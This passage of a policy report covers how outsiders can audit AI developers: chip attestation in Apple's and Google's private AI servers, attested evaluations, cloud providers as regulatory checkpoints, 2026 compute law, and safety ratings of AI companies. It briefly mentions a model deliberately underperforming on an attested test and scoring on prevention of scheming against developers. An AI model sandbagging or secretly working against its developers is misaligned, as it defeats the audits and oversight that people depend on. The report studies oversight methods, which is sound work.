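| DeepSeek-V4 on Ascend | Rarely, outside China | Yes | The model, but not the Ascend service |
| Marin on TPUs | Yes, sometimes free | Yes, with data and code | The model and its training |

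### Hardware or permission

For closed models, the developer's refusal to share the model is by far a bigger obstacle for auditors than getting chips. Auditors couldn't run Claude even if Google and Amazon gave them all the chips they wanted, because Anthropic keeps the weights. If Anthropic shared the weights and its serving software, auditors could immediately rent all three kinds of chip and run Claude on them.

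Jalapeño would limit audits, but in a narrower way. An auditor with an OpenAI model's weights could run the model on GPUs and learn most of what there is to know about its behaviour, including whether it helps with weapons or deceives users. The auditor would miss faults that occur only on Jalapeño, like the TPU faults that affected Claude, and could not confirm that a particular answer came from the model OpenAI said it was running.

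Few outsiders could reproduce a frontier training run even if the developer published everything, because they lack the compute.

A developer with a captive chip could remove most of the remaining hardware limit on audits by letting auditors run their tests on the servers it uses for customers and by keeping the five records on Cankaya's list. OpenAI already has four outside organisations working in its offices and could give them this access once Jalapeño is in service.

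## Apple's and Google's private AI servers and what outsiders can check

An auditor who tests a model over the internet usually has to trust the developer about what the servers are running. Apple and Google have each built AI servers that provide better evidence. They wanted to convince phone owners that nobody could read their requests, but the same technique could also support a safety audit.

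### A chip that vouches for its software

The technique is attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement of the software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the steps. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the server starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before running that layer. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip then signs the list of hashes.

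Anyone who wants to use the server can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hashes against a list of approved software. The user also sends a random number that the chip must include in its statement, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.

A hash is only informative if somebody knows which program produces it. Otherwise outsiders learn that the server runs some fixed program, but not what the program does. The best way to show which program produces a hash is a reproducible build, in which the company publishes its source code and anyone who compiles it gets the same file and therefore the same hash.

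### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Its servers must decrypt those requests because methods of computing on encrypted data can't yet handle large language models, according to *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security firm Trail of Bits. Cloud companies often promise not to keep such data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that outsiders can't check these promises, and that engineers fixing a fault may accidentally log thousands of requests.

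Suppose a user asks for a summary of a long email thread. The phone contacts Apple through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address. The phone also attaches a single-use credential that shows the request is legitimate without identifying the user. Apple's load balancer, which spreads requests across the servers, replies with a list of servers that are probably free. The load balancer receives no information about who sent the request, so an attacker who had tampered with one server couldn't use it to direct a particular person's requests there.

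The phone then checks each server's attestation against a public log of Apple's software releases, and encrypts the emails so that only servers that pass can read them. One of these servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

Several features stop the server from doing anything else with the emails. Secure boot lets it run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine, and it can't load more code later. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging, so its own staff can't look at requests even in an emergency. Each restart creates a new encryption key for the server's storage, which makes anything left there unreadable. Apple also takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, then rechecks the machine at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process.

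Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without outsiders noticing. It promised to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days, so for up to three months phones may send requests to software that no outsider has examined. The log works mainly as a deterrent, because Apple could not later deny having approved the software.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual research environment that lets anyone with a recent Mac start a copy of the server software, modify it and look for flaws. Apple also published the source code of some key components and offered up to $1 million for taking control of a server through a user's request, and up to $100,000 for getting a server to run code missing from its attestation. The research environment uses demonstration models, so researchers can use it to study how the software handles a request, but not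 how Apple's own models behave.

Trail of Bits called Apple's design "exceptional" and said it took an extremely high amount of effort. Apple made that effort for privacy, which it has long used to sell phones. Customers may not reward a company as much for proof that its model is safe.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google introduced a similar system for Pixel phones in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes two kinds of protected server. The ordinary servers use AMD processors with enclaves, isolated areas whose memory the chip encrypts so that the machine's operator can't read it. The TPU servers have a hardened platform that Google considers comparable to an enclave. Nobody can log into it, and its attestation relies on Titan, a security chip that Google also designed.

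A request travels through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly to a frontend server, then to a server that chooses a TPU. After the model answers, another server checks that the answer complies with Google's policies and doesn't include copyrighted material.

In Apple's system, the phone compares the server's attestation with the public log. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google's phones instead rely on checks inside Google. The phone encrypts the request with a Google public key. Keystore, an internal Google service, holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers that have a token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns work to Google's machines. Borg Prime issues the token after verifying the server's attestation. At launch, Google published hashes of the server software but not the software itself.

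Anderson and colleagues work for NCC Group, a security consultancy that Google hired to review its private AI server system. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, mostly between April and September 2025. They reported 11 findings, rating three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium-risk findings were flaws that would let an attacker overload a server's memory, which threatens the service but not privacy.

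The third medium finding concerned timing. A phone proves it is genuine shortly before it sends a request. If only one person used the service during that period, Google could match the two events and work out who sent the request. The same method might identify someone with unusual habits, such as regularly uploading very large documents. Google replied that so many people use the system at once that their traffic hides any individual. The consultants rated the attack hard to carry out but still considered timing the most prominent privacy risk, partly because a lone insider could try it with little chance of detection.

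Other weaknesses could have misled auditors. A tool for verifying Google's software records repeated whatever text it received, so an attacker could make it print a false confirmation. Google said it had fixed this. Google's instructions also didn't explain how to recognise a genuine signing key, so an auditor who followed them could have approved software signed with a fake one.

The consultants' contract excluded the AMD platform and the phone apps. They were not allowed to open some internal systems, so Google crashed the programs during a screen-sharing session to show that a crash left no copy of the programs' memory behind. The report concluded that "only Google, and external auditors granted access by Google" could tell whether someone had compromised the system.

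Anderson and colleagues judged that Google had given users strong protection against rogue employees, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data. They thought this was unavoidable because whoever designs a chip can build in a way to leak the data it processes. Google promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, publish more of its software and expand its rewards for reporting flaws.

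### Siri on Google's cloud

Apple's and Google's systems began to overlap in June 2026, when Apple introduced five models that it had built with Google and trained on TPUs in the cloud. Four run on Apple's own chips, two on users' devices and two on Apple's servers. The fifth and strongest, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres and handles complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses tools.

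Accounts differ on whether these models are Gemini. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) describes the new Siri as running on a custom Gemini model. But the Apple executive Amar Subramanya said the four models for Apple's chips were trained on proprietary data and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). For the whole family, Apple says only that it used the technologies behind Gemini, so the strongest model could be more closely based on Gemini. Attestation can't settle the question, because a hash of a model's weights identifies the file but doesn't reveal the training data or whether another model's outputs influenced it.

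Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company kept its privacy rules on machines it doesn't own. The servers combine Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan chip. Apple controls the software, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. At least two independent manufacturers must vouch for the software on any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

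In 2024, Apple showed that one company could build the whole chain. In 2026, it extended the system to other companies' chips, which suggests that a developer doesn't need to own its hardware to let outsiders check its servers.

### From a private server to an audited model

None of this shows that a model is safe. If a model on one of these servers gave a user instructions for making a nerve agent, every signature would still be valid, and the privacy rules would hide the conversation from the company's staff. Attestation also wouldn't have exposed the compiler fault that degraded Claude in 2025, because the servers were running the software Anthropic had installed. But it could have shown an auditor that Claude's servers on Amazon's cloud ran different software from Anthropic's own servers.

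Testing has the opposite weakness. It can expose problems but can't confirm which version of a model the company is serving, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors evaluate developers' systems and also verify their safety and security claims. Attestation could help with part of that verification.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for users to check that the model answering them is the one that earned a published test score. The auditor loads encrypted test questions and scoring code into an enclave, and the developer loads the model's encrypted weights. The enclave runs the test, and the chip signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, code and questions. The statement goes into a public log. When a user later sends the model a question, the server checks that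 the hash of its weights matches the one in the log and returns the answer with a signed statement that the user can check.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's enclaves with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The enclaves run on ordinary processors, so the model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 58.9% to 51.4%, partly because of the compression and partly because the two set-ups handled context differently. GPUs with built-in protection should be far cheaper. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% for Nvidia's H100.

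Google has come closest to doing this with a commercial model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes how outsiders tested a Gemini Flash-Lite model inside a protected H100 server without seeing its weights, while Google couldn't see their questions. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used questions about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test of harmful content in a local context. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

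The questions need to stay secret because a developer that has seen a test can train for it, even by accident. Each side in the pilot had to approve the code before it ran. For code that one side wanted to hide, the method allows only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google couldn't rewrite all of Gemini's private code to meet this condition, so AVERI accepted some code it couldn't inspect. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the individual builds of the operating system. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and give no scores for the model.

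The pilot didn't tie its results to the Gemini that customers use. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, the services through which businesses rent Gemini, Claude and other models, gave customers attested inference. Google uses attested TPUs to serve phones and has separately run an attested test on Nvidia chips, but no frontier developer appears to have combined attested serving and attested testing for its ordinary customers.

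Even with a complete system, if a model deliberately underperformed during the test, the chip would sign an accurate record of a misleading score. To show how a model was trained, a developer would also have to attest the training run, including its data and code. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, which depend on the developer's cooperation, now slow such tests more than the hardware does. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is researching these methods with OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran the pilot, according to NIST's *Announcement*.

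### Who vouches for the chip

A company that designs its own chips can add protection without waiting for a supplier. When Google launched Private AI Compute, it could offer its most capable Gemini models on hardened TPUs, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. A few months earlier, Schnabl and colleagues had written that protected GPUs could not yet work together on one model, which ruled out the largest models. Apple's use of Nvidia GPUs for its strongest model suggests that the advantage of in-house chips has since shrunk.

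Owning the chips also removes a safeguard. Trask and colleagues explain that with an ordinary enclave, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to conspire to read a user's data or fake a result. When Google runs a model on TPUs in its own data centre, it is both the cloud company and the chip maker, and it holds the signing keys. An outsider who already trusts Google loses little, but an auditor checking the developer can't assume it is honest.

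Using chips from several manufacturers reduces this problem but makes leaks more likely. Suppose two manufacturers each have a 2% chance of having lost control of their signing keys (an invented figure), and a developer runs the same audit on both companies' chips. Someone would need both keys to fake matching results, and the chance that both are lost is 0.04% if the losses are independent. But one lost key could be enough to leak the model or the test questions, and the chance of losing at least one is almost 4%, compared with 2% for a single manufacturer. Developers who worry most about theft of their weights may therefore prefer a single manufacturer, even though auditors should usually prefer two.

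Attested audits may be easier to believe from a developer that buys its chips than from one that makes them. If Anthropic offered such audits of Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia would vouch for the hardware, although it has agreed to invest in Anthropic. If OpenAI did the same on its Jalapeño chip, it would be vouching for its own hardware unless it added a security chip from another manufacturer, as Apple did on Google's cloud.

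## Chip and cloud suppliers as a check on AI developers

A developer that makes its own chip has no outside manufacturer to vouch for the hardware and fewer suppliers that could refuse to serve it. Some researchers think such refusals could slow dangerous AI development, and others want governments to have cloud companies help enforce safety rules. Both ideas work best when the supplier and the developer are separate companies.

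### Five companies or one

*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, describes an imaginary industry of five companies, each the only one at its stage. One produces GPUs, one maintains operating systems, one collects training data, one trains base models, and one fine-tunes them (adapts them with further training). If any of them decided that AI was becoming frightening, it could hold back, and the other four would have no competitor to turn to. It probably couldn't stop progress completely, because the others could still improve AI in other ways. But if one company did all five jobs, any slowdown would depend on that company's caution.

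AI Impacts concludes that AI is easiest to slow when companies merge or cooperate with competitors at their own stage of the supply chain and stay out of the other stages. Competition authorities usually worry more about mergers between competitors than about mergers between companies at different stages. AI Impacts thinks this priority makes sense only when faster progress is clearly good.

The argument depends heavily on each stage having a single company. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each company has a 20% chance of holding back when AI looks dangerous, and that companies decide independently. With one company at each of five stages, the chance that at least one holds back is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With three competitors at a stage, customers can go elsewhere unless all three hold back, which has a 0.2^3, or 0.8%, chance of happening.

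| Structure of the industry | Chance that someone can slow it |
|---|---|
| One company at each of five stages | 67% |
| Three competitors at each of five stages | 4% |
| One company running all five stages | 20% |
| Three competitors, each running all five stages | 0.8% |

Real companies would react to the same news, which would lower the 67% and raise the two smallest figures. In today's supply chain, ASML and TSMC are nearly the only suppliers at their stages, and high-bandwidth memory has three big suppliers, but a developer that wants to rent GPUs can ask many cloud companies.

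The table also contains the best argument for integration. A single company in charge of everything is more likely to stop than several competitors are, because it has nobody to race. AI Impacts accepts this advantage but doesn't want to rely on one company's judgement. Vertical integration also doesn't produce a monopoly by itself. It reduces the number of racers only if the owner keeps its chips from competitors or if the cost of designing chips discourages newcomers. Google is selling TPUs to its rivals.

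SpaceX built Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, to train and run Grok, but Grok didn't use all its capacity, according to *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026). In May 2026 SpaceX leased the site to Anthropic. By November it was earning more than half its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). So an owner of compute may partly withdraw from the AI race, although its chips then help a competitor go faster.

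### What a cloud company can see

The proposals for government enforcement start from the physical nature of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Governments can detect it because a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. They can keep people from getting chips, whereas anyone who has a file of data or code can copy it. They can measure compute in chips or operations, and only a few companies supply it.

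*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers, the companies that supply large-scale computing capacity. Providers would protect models from theft, record who uses how much compute, verify customers' identities and some of their activities, and restrict access for customers who break the rules. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities and report suspicious payments, which lets a government monitor many businesses through a much smaller number of banks. There are far fewer large compute providers than banks.

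Heim and colleagues estimate that training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs for 90 days. Very few customers ask for this much, so a cloud provider can ignore nearly all of its customers. When one does, the provider first establishes who the customer is, including who ultimately owns the company, and asks what the chips are for. During the run, it estimates the operations used by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time and the average utilisation.

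The provider can also check, without reading the customer's code or data, whether the work looks like training. Training keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. If the activity doesn't match what the customer declared, the provider investigates and may inform the regulator. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and learned that they often already collect this kind of information to improve their services.

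Identifying training jobs is less reliable than counting chips. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software sorted AI jobs into ten types with 95% accuracy. If a provider ran 2,000 large jobs a year and 20 of them were reportable (invented figures), a 5% error rate would produce 99 false alarms and 19 correct reports. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, so nobody was trying to disguise a job from the software.

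A customer could split a training run of 10^26 operations between two providers to hide its size, just as people split bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Each provider would see only half of the operations. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers monitor how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, and share information with each other in ways that protect privacy.

A cloud provider can't tell which data a model learned from, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless it sees the customer's code and data or the customer proves these things through attestation.

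### When the provider is the developer

Some companies, such as Google, train models in data centres they own. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to them, so that a developer couldn't escape the rules by calling a training run internal use. But the duties become much weaker when nobody outside the company carries them out.

When a developer owns its chips, protection against theft weakens least, since the developer has good reasons to guard its own models. Identifying the customer becomes a formality, and there is no longer an independent record of training runs. A rented run leaves a contract, invoices and payment records with both companies, while an internal run may leave only scheduling records, which the developer controls.

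Counting operations is harder on a captive chip, which outsiders cannot buy or rent. A regulator can buy an H100 and measure its speed, but for a captive chip it would have to accept the owner's figure. If the owner understated the speed by a third, it would report a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations as 0.8 × 10^26, which is below the threshold.

Verification then depends on employees of the company that made the declaration. Heim and colleagues warn that such a company has "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because it benefits from rapid progress both as a provider and as a developer. They extend the warning to close partners, such as Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic. Federal Trade Commission staff later described the ties between these companies in a report.

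Enforcement is the supplier check that fails most completely when a developer owns its chips. A cloud company that cuts off a customer loses some revenue, but an integrated developer would have to cut itself off. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show that a developer can stop its own training. However, if an integrated developer refused to stop, a regulator would have no separate supplier it could order to cut off access.

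Heim and colleagues propose several remedies. Governments could subject integrated companies to extra outside scrutiny and reporting requirements, protect whistleblowers, and carry out spot checks. They could make a compute provider's operating licence or its access to advanced chips depend on following the rules. In the longer term, they could require providers to be sufficiently independent of the developers they serve, or use competition law to limit the closest partnerships.

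Suppliers further up the supply chain could replace some of the lost records. Broadcom knows how many accelerators it has delivered to OpenAI, and a foundry knows how many chips it has made. Heim and colleagues suggest a chip registry, in which companies would have to report sales and transfers of the most advanced chips. A regulator would then know how much compute an integrated developer owns, but not how the developer uses it.

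A more drastic remedy is unbundling, which governments have used in electricity and railways to separate the network from the companies that run services on it. Aguirre mentions it as a possible way to support outside reporting on AI developers. For Google, it might mean turning the TPU and cloud business into an independent company that served Google DeepMind and Anthropic on the same terms. DeepMind would again have an outside supplier that could report on it, but it would have to pay that supplier's margin, so Google would lose much of the cost saving from integration.

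### The law at the end of 2026

The United States started to build such a system and then stopped. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a model that large. Commerce proposed detailed rules in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce finalized them.

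A Commerce rule of 19 November 2026 created a narrower duty. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, says the rule closes a gap that let customers rent, in third countries, chips they couldn't import. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers later, and that it counts the combined capacity of linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

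The rule counts compute as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Heim and colleagues estimate that this many chips would need well over a decade to complete 10^26 operations.

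In practice, data centres will have to find out who their customers are and who owns them, much as Heim and colleagues wanted. But the test is where a company has its headquarters, not how safely it develops AI. Above the threshold, Chinese developers need a supplier with a licence and American developers don't, however careful either is. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its controls on model weights.

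Congress was meanwhile considering the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that would require safeguards to help show whether an exported chip has been diverted, such as inspections, company statements or signals from the chip itself. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes a March 2026 version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that inspections need only be "periodic", which could give inspected companies time to move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. On 18 November Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act.

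Researchers have proposed other on-chip safeguards that would go further. A chip could count the operations it performs, limit how many other chips it works with, or stop unless someone regularly renews its licence. An integrated company could adopt these ideas quickly because it can change its next chip without persuading customers, whereas a company that sells chips has to consider what buyers and competitors will accept. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that they could build the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's industry association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

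However, an integrated developer has less reason to install a lock that somebody else controls. If it holds the key itself, the lock can't stop it from breaking the rules. The March version of the bill wouldn't require locks on chips that a developer keeps in American data centres, because it covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad.

The European Union relies on developers to report themselves. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the old American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 also puts its duties on developers, and covers those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

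Neither law makes cloud companies report their customers' training runs, so a developer has the same duties whether it owns its chips or rents them, and renting doesn't automatically give regulators the second set of records that Heim and colleagues wanted.

### Whether suppliers refuse

Cloud companies sometimes drop customers because of their conduct. Amazon, for example, stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 over violent posts. But there is no well-known case of a supplier denying chips or cloud capacity to a frontier developer because its models were unsafe.

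In July 2025 Microsoft was preparing to offer xAI's Grok 4 to its cloud customers when the Grok chatbot posted pro-Hitler messages on X. Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025) reports that one source called some of Microsoft's early test results "very ugly", and that Microsoft prepared a private preview instead of a general release. Microsoft later opened Grok 4 to its cloud customers and advertised the platform's safety controls in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*. Because Microsoft had held back only a sales channel, xAI could lose customers but could continue its research, as it had its own data centre for training.

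SpaceX made the most explicit threat when it leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026. Musk wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The condition wasn't in the press release, and Roytburg couldn't establish whether it was in the contract. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) assumes that Musk would decide what counted as harm and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

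Musk soon softened the threat. On 10 July he promised never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", the Miami Herald reports. By November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya had suggested that SpaceX could use the contract's 90-day exit clause to cancel during a shortage and offer the same capacity at two or three times the price, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Musk replied that the clause worked both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap.

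Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under their May agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), so SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in revenue by ending it. SpaceX could afford to do so if other customers were waiting for the capacity, but it could then also charge Anthropic more. A supplier is therefore most able to drop a developer over safety concerns when keeping that developer would be most profitable.

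Amazon may have had more effect without withholding anything. In June 2026 the US government banned foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models three days after launching Fable 5. Nolan's (2026) *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the model with senior officials.

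If those reports are right, a supplier told the government about a possible danger and let it decide what to do, roughly as Heim and colleagues had in mind. The example is hard to interpret, though, because Amazon supplies Anthropic, owns shares in it and builds competing models, so it had commercial reasons both to help and to hurt Anthropic. The reports also mention other causes, including fears of Chinese access to the model.

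Suppliers in the most concentrated markets still have leverage over every integrated developer. Google and OpenAI both rely on Broadcom, though OpenAI's work with Samsung may slightly reduce its dependence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also all still need TSMC and the same few memory makers.

In principle, TSMC could slow all AI developers, whether or not they design their own chips. This would be a crude check, because a foundry can't see what models will run on the chips it makes. If it refused new orders, developers could continue for some time on the chips they already had, and safety researchers would lose future chips along with everyone else. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but American export rules left it little choice. This suggests that concentrated suppliers are an effective check when a government orders them to act, and it is much weaker evidence that they would act alone.

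### Competition law

Suppliers who want to act together on safety also have to consider competition law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production or research. In *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua point out that chip makers could lawfully agree on security features for AI accelerators, but that a badly designed agreement might shut out newcomers.

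Suppose Nvidia, AMD and Google agreed to put the same tamper-resistant security module in every accelerator and asked cloud companies to buy nothing else. If anyone could build the module from a published design, the agreement would put new chip companies at little disadvantage, but if the three owned the patents and charged heavily for them, it would protect them from new competitors as well as protecting the public.

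An agreement between developers to pause training would be riskier, because it limits research directly. In an earlier paper, *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield examined this tension for 14 kinds of cooperation, including OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building very powerful AI before OpenAI does. A law requiring the safeguard or the pause would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the law instead of making a private deal.

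AI Impacts prefers an industry with cooperation between competitors and separation between stages. This is hard to achieve under current law because competition authorities are wary of the cooperation and have only limited power to impose the separation.

Belfield (2023), in *Compute and Antitrust*, argues that compute is easier to divide than data or talent. A regulator could split a cloud company into two with similar numbers of data centres, whereas employees might respond to a split by leaving. Regulators can also block integration before it happens. When Nvidia tried to buy Arm, it promised to keep Arm neutral towards Nvidia's competitors, but the European Commission found the promise inadequate. Belfield adds that opposition from one major regulator is usually enough to end a global merger.

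Merger control doesn't apply to the developers in this report, however. Google designed the TPU itself and OpenAI hired its own chip team, so there was no purchase for a regulator to block. To separate either company's chips from its models, a government would probably have to pass a new law or prove that the company had abused a dominant position.

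## Safety records of companies with and without their own chips

A government would find it hard to separate Google's or OpenAI's chips from their models, and would have less reason to try if owning chips did not make developers less careful. Several organisations rate AI companies on safety. Among the companies they cover, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI differ widely in how much of their hardware they design.

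### Seven companies and their chips

Google, Amazon and Microsoft had their own chips in service when the raters collected their evidence. OpenAI's Jalapeño was not yet in service, and Anthropic had not announced its chip team.

Meta described the first version of its chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), in 2023 and the second in 2024. It built both mainly for the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. It trained its Llama language models on Nvidia GPUs, so its own chips did little to help it develop frontier models.

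Meta's safety record has been uneven. Its 2025 safety framework is one of the few that describe concrete threat scenarios, such as a model breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help. But the model card for Llama 4, released that April, was thin. Meta wrote a fuller safety and preparedness report for its 2026 model Muse Spark.

xAI runs Grok on Nvidia GPUs that its parent SpaceX owns. Elon Musk's carmaker, Tesla, has designed chips for its cars since 2019, but it broke up the team behind Dojo, its training computer, in 2025. In 2026 Musk announced Terafab, a chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build together. None of this had given Grok a custom chip by the time of the ratings.

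xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised to share test results, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. xAI's draft framework had contained specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final version, published that August, left the thresholds out.

All seven companies have published a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the 2025 versions. Microsoft and Meta set conditions for halting development, while Amazon and xAI did not. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all had their own chips, so owning chips is a poor guide to whether a company set such conditions.

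### How the raters score

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that people might lose control of
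- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to American grade points, in which an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates risk management, scored only the written frameworks of 12 companies, using 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving more credit when a company said it "will" do something than when it said it "may consider" it. They weighted individual criteria by importance and gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company that matched the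 best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also scores companies on what they do. The score is 27% risk assessment and 21% prevention of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The rest covers safety research, misuse, security, planning and sharing information about risks.

| Company | Own accelerator when graded | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
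|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (DeepMind) | TPU, for training and running Gemini | C (2.01) | 20% | 21% |
| Amazon | Trainium, shared with customers | Not graded | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | MTIA, mainly for posts and advertisements | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 5% |
| Microsoft | Maia, alongside many GPUs | Not graded | 18% | 3% |
| OpenAI | None in service | C (2.28) | 33% | 17% |
| Anthropic | None | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 27% |
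| xAI | None for Grok | F (0.65) | 16% | 3% |

All three raters put Anthropic first, and two put OpenAI second. They agree much less about the rest. SaferAI scores Meta slightly above Google, but AI Lab Watch scores it far below. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google's framework leaves more to the company's discretion. AI Lab Watch gives credit for published research and tests, where Google is much stronger.

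A fourth rating, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers openness about data, risks and a model's effects, which overlaps only partly with safety. Aigazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* gives scores out of 100 of 46 for Anthropic, 41 for Google, 39 for Amazon, 35 for OpenAI and 31 for Meta. All five scored below 50, with no clear divide between companies that own chips and those that don't.

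### Critics and replies

The institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on what companies choose to publish and can't easily distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. If four reviewers graded each domain (the real number isn't public) and one of them had graded Google a full letter higher in all six, Google's score would have risen by 0.25, nearly the whole gap between Google and OpenAI.

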